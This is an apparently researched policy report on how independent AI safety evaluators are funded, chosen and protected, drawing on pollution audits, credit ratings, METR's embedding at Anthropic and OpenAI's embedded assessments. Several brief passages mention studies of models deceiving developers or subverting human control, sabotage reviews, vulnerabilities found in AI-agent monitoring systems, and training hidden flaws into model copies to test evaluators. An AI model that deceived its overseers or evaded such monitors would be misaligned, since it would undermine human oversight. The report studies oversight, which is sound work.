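A developer can also get lenient reports without pressuring anyone. Suppose only two of five honest firms would call a borderline model safe. A developer that has read their earlier reports can hire one of those two. It can also negotiate a narrow scope. Desai (2026), who heads Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers may mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system when major risks fall outside its scope.

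Evaluators have a reputation to protect, which gives them a reason to be strict, since clients may leave a firm that approved a model shortly before a disaster, but this is not always enough. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

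### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on a different arrangement comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996, its most polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which they hired and paid themselves. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

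In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test new rules. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new rules for 2009 and 2010.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
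| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | Whatever the plant and the auditor agreed | 45,000 rupees in 2009; between 35,000 and 52,500 in 2010, depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning |

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the college staff to some of the plants that were under the old rules, without telling the auditors, so they could compare reported and true pollution in both groups.

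Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants emitted too much dust and soot, while the college staff found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules reduced this to roughly 5%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore came from the rules, not from better auditors.

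Plants under the new rules also polluted less. Their average emissions about six months after the last audits were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above. The size of the average effect is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules contributed a lot to it. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect shrank by a third to a half.

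Duflo and her co-authors introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though there are some clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of 2010, when the bonus for accuracy began. Auditors whose readings had recently been checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules. The researchers think the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win clients, and without checks an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings.

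They tentatively estimated that the new rules cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The regulator made random assignment compulsory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie, one of the experiment's funders, reports that the revised scheme cited the findings.

### Which parts would work for AI

The central pool and the fixed fee would be the easiest parts to copy. The Gujarat case also shows that the fee has to cover the cost of the work, because an evaluator that bids too low has to skip some tests.

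Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluations. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all trained to take the same measurements, but only two or three evaluators may be able to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. An independent body could still exclude any with ties to the developer and choose at random from the rest. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to get to know a client, as they would with frontier AI developers.

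Checks would work for some tasks. The college staff measured the same chemicals at the same outlet, usually within a couple of weeks. A second AI evaluator could rerun a hacking test on a saved copy of the model, if the developer kept one and granted access. Reviews of safety arguments are much harder to check, because careful reviewers can disagree and no measurement can settle who is right.

A bonus for accuracy also needs a known right answer, which the organisers could create. The Gujarat paper cites a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, the organisers could train a hidden flaw into some copies of a model, leave others unchanged, and pay evaluators for telling them apart. The unchanged copies would help detect false alarms, which some AI evaluators may gain from raising.

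AI evaluation mostly lacks the power that the regulator had in Gujarat. Plants there cleaned up because an honest report could lead to the loss of their electricity supply. The White House accord creates no such penalty, so even an accurate report on a dangerous model may change nothing unless the company's board or its customers act on it. Reform might also improve honesty less in AI evaluation than it did in Gujarat, because the old system there was so bad that almost any serious reform would have improved it, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent their results.

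### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The borrower usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many securities built from risky mortgages, and those securities then collapsed in value.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that connect credit ratings with business interests. Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at one rating agency judged the same type of complex debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business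 at stake.

Borrowers still choose and pay the rating agencies, despite the reforms after the crisis. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which agencies would take their fees up front. This resembles AEF-1's ban on fees that depend on the results and has the same gap, because a disappointed borrower can still take its next deal to another agency. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have an independent board assign agencies to certain new securities, but the final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea.

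Issuers still pay for their own credit ratings partly because too few investors are willing to pay for ratings that others can learn for free. AI evaluations have the same problem, since nobody wants to pay alone for a safety report that everyone can read.

### Six ways to pay for AI evaluations

The table compares the main options. The differences in the last column are easy to overlook, but they matter because whoever can stop the funding has influence even if they never choose an evaluator.

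| Scheme | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by the company | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Philanthropy | Donors choose whom to fund; developers choose whom to admit | Foundations and individuals | The donors |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Several developers | Each developer, for its own share |
| Clearinghouse with an opt-in fee | The clearinghouse | Developers that join | Each developer, by leaving |
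| Compulsory levy | A public body or a clearinghouse | All large developers | The legislature |
| Government testing | A government agency | Taxpayers | The government and the legislature |

### Paid auditing and the December deadline

Company-paid work is growing fastest. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) describes AI safety auditing as a new commercial industry, with OpenAI and Anthropic as customers. Firms that do older kinds of auditing are entering it too. Desai reports that the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has launched a joint service with the certifier AIUC. The service combines a standard audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

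The White House accord will soon add to the demand for external auditors, because each of the six companies has promised to hire one by 31 December 2026. According to Stan, they agreed to this at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

A company can keep this promise just by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for reporting. The board committee meant to review compliance in January may therefore hold its first meeting before the auditor has found anything out.

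Desai points out that the accord does not specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors and independent reviews of their work. Such rules would probably benefit an established, accredited firm like hers, but she is right about what the accord leaves out.

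The companies could reduce the conflict without any new law. Their independent board committees could hire the auditors, as the audit committees of listed American companies do for financial audits. A committee could also sign a three-year, fixed-fee contract and promise to publish its reasons if it ended the contract early. In the invented example, that would protect the evaluator from losing $1.2 million of profit over one harsh report, at least until the contract came up for renewal. The committee still would not be neutral, because directors also answer to shareholders.

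### How fragile donations can be

Evaluators funded by philanthropy don't need the developer's money, but they still need its permission to see the model. They also depend on their donors, some of whom hold AI shares, and a large donor can stop giving suddenly. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, AI safety lost about $32 million a year in grants, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Public money isn't always independent of private donors. The same article reports that the US National Science Foundation ran its $10.9 million programme on AI safety in partnership with Open Philanthropy, the largest private funder.

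The article's main example is Redwood Research, whose revenue fell to almost nothing in 2024. The claim that donors stopped giving is an inference from Redwood's tax filing, which doesn't name the donors, and the article includes the caveat that a grant may simply have ended.

Bookkeeping alone could produce such a fall. If a charity receives a three-year grant of $9 million and records it all at the start, its revenue is $9 million in the first year and zero in the next two, even though it spends a steady $3 million a year. Something like this may have happened at Redwood, which had received about $25 million from Open Philanthropy over the years.

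Redwood's assets are a better guide to its financial position than its revenue. The article says they dropped from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years, but this is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and received almost nothing, which explains only about half of the drop. To account for the rest, it would have had to spend about $12.6 million in 2023, more than four times what it spent in 2024. At least one of the figures is therefore probably wrong or measures something different.

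If the $6.5 million figure is right, Redwood could have continued for a little over two years at its 2024 rate of spending. That is a reasonable reserve for a small charity, and Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant later removed the immediate danger. But whether Redwood had a secure future or closed within a few years still depended on one funder's decision. An evaluator in that position would be wise to keep at least two years' costs in reserve, so it could finish its work even if it lost its main donor.

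### Pooled funds, clearinghouses and levies

Several developers could pay into one fund, which would then choose and pay the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that the largest companies would each pay $10 million to $50 million a year, which they say is similar to what big American companies pay their financial auditors. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, would provide the initial money. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly because competitors who pool resources may face antitrust problems. The nonprofit would also move evaluators to a different company after a set period.

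Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners set up an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The comparison is encouraging, but boiler owners wanted strict inspections because an explosion would destroy their own buildings, whereas much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the company.

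A pooled fund makes it harder for a developer to punish a particular evaluator, but large contributors keep some power over the fund. Suppose one developer pays in $50 million and four others pay $25 million each. If the largest contributor leaves after a harsh report, the fund loses a third of its income, and its managers know this when they choose who will assess that company. Requiring three years' notice before a company can leave would help. A fund would be a poor source of money for research on whether AI development should slow down, because a finding that it should would hurt every contributor.

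Insurers might be better placed to pay evaluators in one respect, because an insurer that has to cover the damage wants an accurate report. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers lower their premiums for companies that undergo credible assessments. However, they admit that a global disaster is hard to insure, and they think strong liability laws would have to come first.

The proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published in September. Garcia and Siegel Singh, who wrote it, want a federal clearinghouse that would do the following:

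- accredit auditors who meet minimum standards
- collect fees from developers that choose to take part
- support new firms that want to become auditors
- assign auditors to audits, so that developers can't choose their own

The support for new firms matters because neutral assignment achieves little if there is only one qualified auditor. The voluntary fee is the weak point. In Gujarat, a plant that refused to submit an audit risked closure, but a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could leave the clearinghouse. It would stay only if membership brought something valuable, such as access to government contracts.

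A compulsory levy would prevent developers from opting out. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act set a precedent in financial auditing by creating a board to supervise auditors and funding it with a compulsory fee on listed companies. At Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05%, a levy on $400 billion of capital spending would raise $200 million a year, without giving any company a say in who received it. Developers could still lobby lawmakers to cut the rate. They would also share an interest in accreditation rules that favour lenient auditors, so the body that spends the money should not include company representatives.

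The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill dated June, has a subtitle on independent verification. Congress could add a levy and neutral assignment of evaluators there, although developers would probably fight both.

### Government testing

A government that tests models itself doesn't need to please the developer to get paid. Newsday (2026) reports that, under an executive order issued in June, federal agencies can spend up to a month examining the most advanced models for national security risks before release. Developers can refuse to take part. The US standards agency, NIST, also runs a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, which makes it harder to prepare a model for the test. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST warned that the first version has few tasks and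 that a published result is not an official endorsement.

Government testing has its own conflicts of interest. An administration that wants its country to lead in AI, or that depends on donations from AI executives, may not welcome a damaging result. Federation of American Scientists authors Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to act independently, so they propose that private auditors do the testing under government oversight. But a federal clearinghouse could face the same political pressure as an agency.

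Secrecy makes such pressure hard to detect. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates urged the president to publish the rules for the pre-release reviews, which the administration had kept confidential. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* on a lawsuit over how little the agencies have revealed about their tests. Even if some results have to stay secret, the government could disclose who chooses the tests, which models it has examined and whether anyone overruled the testers.

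## Access, the right to publish and protection from retaliation

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. It also depends on the developer for internal data, the right to publish its findings, and access to the next model.

In its summary of 1 September 2026, METR (2026) said that its work on Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, was unpaid but relied mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. It drafted the summary for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed these arrangements, but readers can't see what Anthropic changed.

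Companies had similar power over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

### METR inside Anthropic

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did, and cited as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

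METR's staff were already at Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They had started work there on 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

On 15 October Anthropic announced the new terms, under which six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. They also received company equipment and a place to work (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions of certain sensitive details. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would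 instead see the evidence and give the public their conclusions.

METR published its assessment on 5 November, after the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

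Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason, especially for people who fear a race between companies. But it could justify withholding almost anything useful on this subject, because evidence of how a company speeds up its research will nearly always interest its rivals. METR describes the company's right as covering "any non-public information", which is much broader than the redactions the October terms allow. The work began in August, so those terms may not have applied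 to all of it.

METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have read it differently, but the public has to rely on METR's reading. An evaluator can help by also assessing the redactions, as METR (2025) did when it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage (the danger that a model secretly undermines its developer's work). It found the redactions justified on balance.

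The access did reveal something that outsiders could not have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

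### Who pays METR

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organiser TED. Later supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies or from frontier companies' staff.

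The list still includes some indirect ties. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. METR also uses large amounts of free computing credits, or tokens.

In August 2026 METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If each employee costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, that would support 35 people for about four years. An AI company can't threaten an organisation with that much funding by cancelling a contract. METR could probably also afford to buy much of the computing it now gets free, which would remove an easy criticism, but it can't buy access to unreleased models.

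### The case that METR is no real check

The blogger SE Gyges replied to Amodei's essay with *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and argued that it is not. The article appeared a month before Anthropic announced its detailed terms, but most of the objections still apply.

Gyges starts with the social ties that METR has disclosed. An embedded evaluator may spend months among her friends or her boss's friends. The arrangement could also create new friendships, and sharing an office with the people you assess makes it harder to accuse them of carelessness. METR could reduce this risk by rotating evaluators and having colleagues who never enter the building review the evaluators' conclusions.

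Gyges's objections about money vary more in strength. Free tokens have a cash value, and Gyges thinks METR's may be worth millions of dollars. The article also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the research institute RAND, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects everyone understood the money would end up at METR, but concedes this can't be proved. Even if the suspicion is right, this is a weaker tie than a payment from Anthropic, because the main donors behind Coefficient Giving have moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit.

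Evaluators are also limited by their small staff. Gyges counted about 35 people at METR, few of whom worked directly on evaluating models, and METR's website now lists 27 technical staff. The six embedded evaluators can't watch everything at Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees, or almost 900 for each evaluator. But a small team can still find important faults if it chooses well where to look. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents.

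METR's weak legal position is the hardest of Gyges's objections to answer, though Gyges treats it as the least important. Anthropic can end the arrangement, and METR's staff know it, whereas a company can't opt out of legally required supervision. Gyges calls Amodei's comparison with bank supervision a malicious lie. The article shows that the comparison is poor, but offers little evidence that Amodei meant to deceive.

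People at METR agree with some of this. METR said years ago that nobody should describe its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. It also said that the methods it used in its 2025 sabotage review would not withstand a developer who tried to game them. METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. In Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Even a perfectly independent evaluator would have this problem. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, while METR often has to work out what to measure.

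### What METR's criticism of Anthropic proves

METR's best defence is its published criticism of Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's argument that its models were not yet dangerously accelerating AI research, and said Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers.

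In October METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's case, on whether its models might pursue harmful aims of their own. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Five days later, in an amended share prospectus, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have contributed to the decision, but the timing alone can't show that.

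METR does publish criticism that Anthropic doesn't welcome, and Anthropic gave it more access after the harsh review in May. This is good evidence that the company will accept some criticism. But outsiders can't see which criticisms METR softened or left out. In both of its autumn reviews, METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low and objected mainly to the company's evidence and reasoning, which is a kind of criticism a company can tolerate.

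The estimate that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast wasn't clearly bad for the company either. It appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading and may have pleased investors. METR may have been right each time. But METR has not yet had to publish a finding that would justify delaying a profitable model, and until it does, we won't know whether the arrangement can survive such a finding.

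### OpenAI's assessors and the Forum's five conditions

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

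Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will study the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation by its models. They can read the models' raw written reasoning, including that of at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

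Under the terms, Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, so if it found that such a model was deceiving its developers, the public would not hear about it from Transluce. The full findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least question the company's managers. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but a company could use them as a pretext to keep out a known critic. Publishing the number of people OpenAI rejected would make this easier to notice.

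Apollo's pilot is larger, with six people working for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert human control and for features of training that encourage such attempts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but does not think the pilots fulfil Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Transluce expects deeper access in early 2027, so the pilots may still lead to what Altman promised.

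AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September, offers a standard for judging such deals. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. The evaluators among them would benefit from better terms, but many signatories are academics with less to gain. The table compares the letter's five conditions with two of the arrangements.

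| The letter's condition | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and full editorial control | Unpaid, with free tokens; no company veto | Unpaid; OpenAI covers computing costs and approves staff |
| Several evaluators with different views and skills | SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate, with less access | One of four assessors |
| Openness, with only limited and temporary redactions | In November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions; no publication on internal-only models |
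| Protection from retaliation | Donors pay, but Anthropic controls access | OpenAI controls access, but disputes can go to a board committee |
| Access equal to that of senior risk staff | Close | Well short |

The third condition is the most demanding. The letter would allow redactions only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety, and only for a limited time. Anthropic's reason for its November redactions might well qualify. A time limit would still have mattered, because a training secret that is valuable in November may be common knowledge a year later. METR could then publish the evidence and outsiders could check METR's judgment, even if the decision it informed was long past.

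Good terms also achieve little if the company ignores the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

### Retaliation against company staff

Evaluators rely on current employees to tell them where to look, and on former employees to explain how a company really works. Companies have several ways to keep both groups from speaking.

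In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign and said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise.

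The threat could deter people from speaking even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they couldn't know whether it would. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained similar terms. He said Anthropic had removed them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. An evaluator that hires from AI companies should ask recruits whether they have signed a promise not to criticise a former employer, and disclose the answer, since a person who may not criticise a company can't properly assess it.

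On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

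Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can have a reasonable rule and enforce it more strictly against people who cause trouble. It would help to know how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same policy. METR kept working with OpenAI after the dispute. Less than two weeks later, it published vulnerabilities that one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee had found in OpenAI's monitoring, and in November it became one of the embedded assessors.

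The dismissals may still affect what evaluators learn. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on about fifteen interviews, and an employee at any company who thinks a frank remark could get her fired will probably say less. A developer could tell its staff in writing what they may share with evaluators, and let them talk without a manager or lawyer in the room. The Forum asks for this kind of direct conversation in its letter. OpenAI's November announcement has a section on discussions with employees, which is a start.

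### Legal protection for outside researchers

Researchers who have no agreement with a company risk losing their accounts or being sued. Testing a model's safeguards usually means trying to get around them, which companies' terms of service often forbid. Reid Southen, a film artist, found in late 2023 that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. He said Midjourney banned him after he reported his first results, and again when he opened a new account.

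*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and report dangerous flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for that research. Some companies had already made such promises to people looking for security holes, but these often did not cover other research on how models behave.

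A criminal could also claim to be a researcher, so a company can't be expected to ignore many questions about nerve agents just because the user says they are for a paper. Longpre and his co-authors suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could offer an independent appeal after a suspension. These measures would protect established academics better than they would protect people like Southen, who had no institution to vouch for him.

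A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety research from a ban on breaking digital locks, partly because it thought researchers' main difficulties came from companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption would not affect. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which protects employees of frontier developers who work on safety and report catastrophic risks. An evaluator who works for an outside nonprofit is not the developer's employee, so contracts and future laws would need to cover her explicitly.

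In 2023 the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech there. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that the suit was about punishing the group for its speech. But even a successful defence takes time and money. The Forum therefore asks in its letter for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Several evaluators could share a legal defence fund, so that a company with a large legal department could not exhaust them one at a time.

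### Bank examiners, whose access rests on law

Amodei's banking comparison is most useful for showing what the AI arrangements lack. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises America's national banks and keeps resident examiners at the largest ones. The law lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. Banks pay for most of this supervision through compulsory fees, but they can't choose their examiners, limit the examination to certain topics or end it after a bad report.

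METR can publish its findings, unlike bank examiners, whose reports are confidential. The public usually learns what examiners found only if the regulator takes formal action or the bank fails. But METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so it has to rely on publicity. A regulator with both powers could demand changes immediately and publish its reasons after the danger had passed.

Examiners do not always use their legal powers. Carmen Segarra, an examiner for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, worked inside Goldman Sachs until the New York Fed fired her in 2012. She said her managers had pressed her to soften a finding that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied firing her over the finding, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit without settling what had happened. The supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, is a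 less disputed case. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

The European Union has gone furthest towards giving AI evaluators similar legal backing. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses access. These experts would not need the developer's goodwill to gain access, but the Commission would have to choose them.

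American companies could imitate part of this by guaranteeing evaluators access, as well as fees, in a multi-year contract. Until the contract ended, a developer could remove an evaluator only if the developer's independent board committee confirmed a security breach.

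## How official expert panels on AI choose and screen members

The European Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model whether or not the developer agrees, but it first has to find people who don't depend on AI companies. The United Nations and the British government have had the same problem with their expert groups.

### From open call to appointment at the United Nations

In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members review research on the opportunities, risks and effects of civilian AI. The panel can't make rules, but governments with few AI experts of their own may rely heavily on its reports. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) and the United Nations' *FAQ* set out most of the selection procedure:

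1. Anyone could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did.
2. Candidates had to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality.
3. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.
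4. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people on the basis of expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender, and also considered nominations from governments.
5. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years.
6. Members must keep disclosing their interests while they serve.

No more than two members may have the same nationality or the same affiliation, and UN employees are not eligible.

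The post is unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. This removes one financial interest but makes others more important. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, told the General Assembly that most members had two or three meetings a week while they wrote their first report. An expert can more easily give that much time if a technology company or a well-funded institute keeps paying her salary.

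Governments strengthened the disclosure rule as they negotiated. A United Nations draft from June 2025 only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The 17 July draft made disclosure compulsory but dropped those three adjectives, so candidates may now feel free to omit ties that they think only look like conflicts.

They also abandoned a plan for a separate selection committee. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a May 2025 version in which a committee of 20 would have appointed the panel's members. The Secretary-General would have chosen half of the committee, and governments would have nominated and elected the other half. Under the final procedure, UN agencies screened the candidates. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, writes in *The UN’s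 AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN bodies often compete for responsibility over AI as donations shrink. An agency competing in this way might prefer experts who favour its programmes, although Oweke gives no example of this happening with the panel.

### Company employees and government nominees

The limit of two members per affiliation prevents any one company from dominating the panel, but it doesn't limit how many members come from the industry as a whole. Two employees from each of twenty AI companies would satisfy it. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. They include a senior director at Google DeepMind and a research scientist at Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026).

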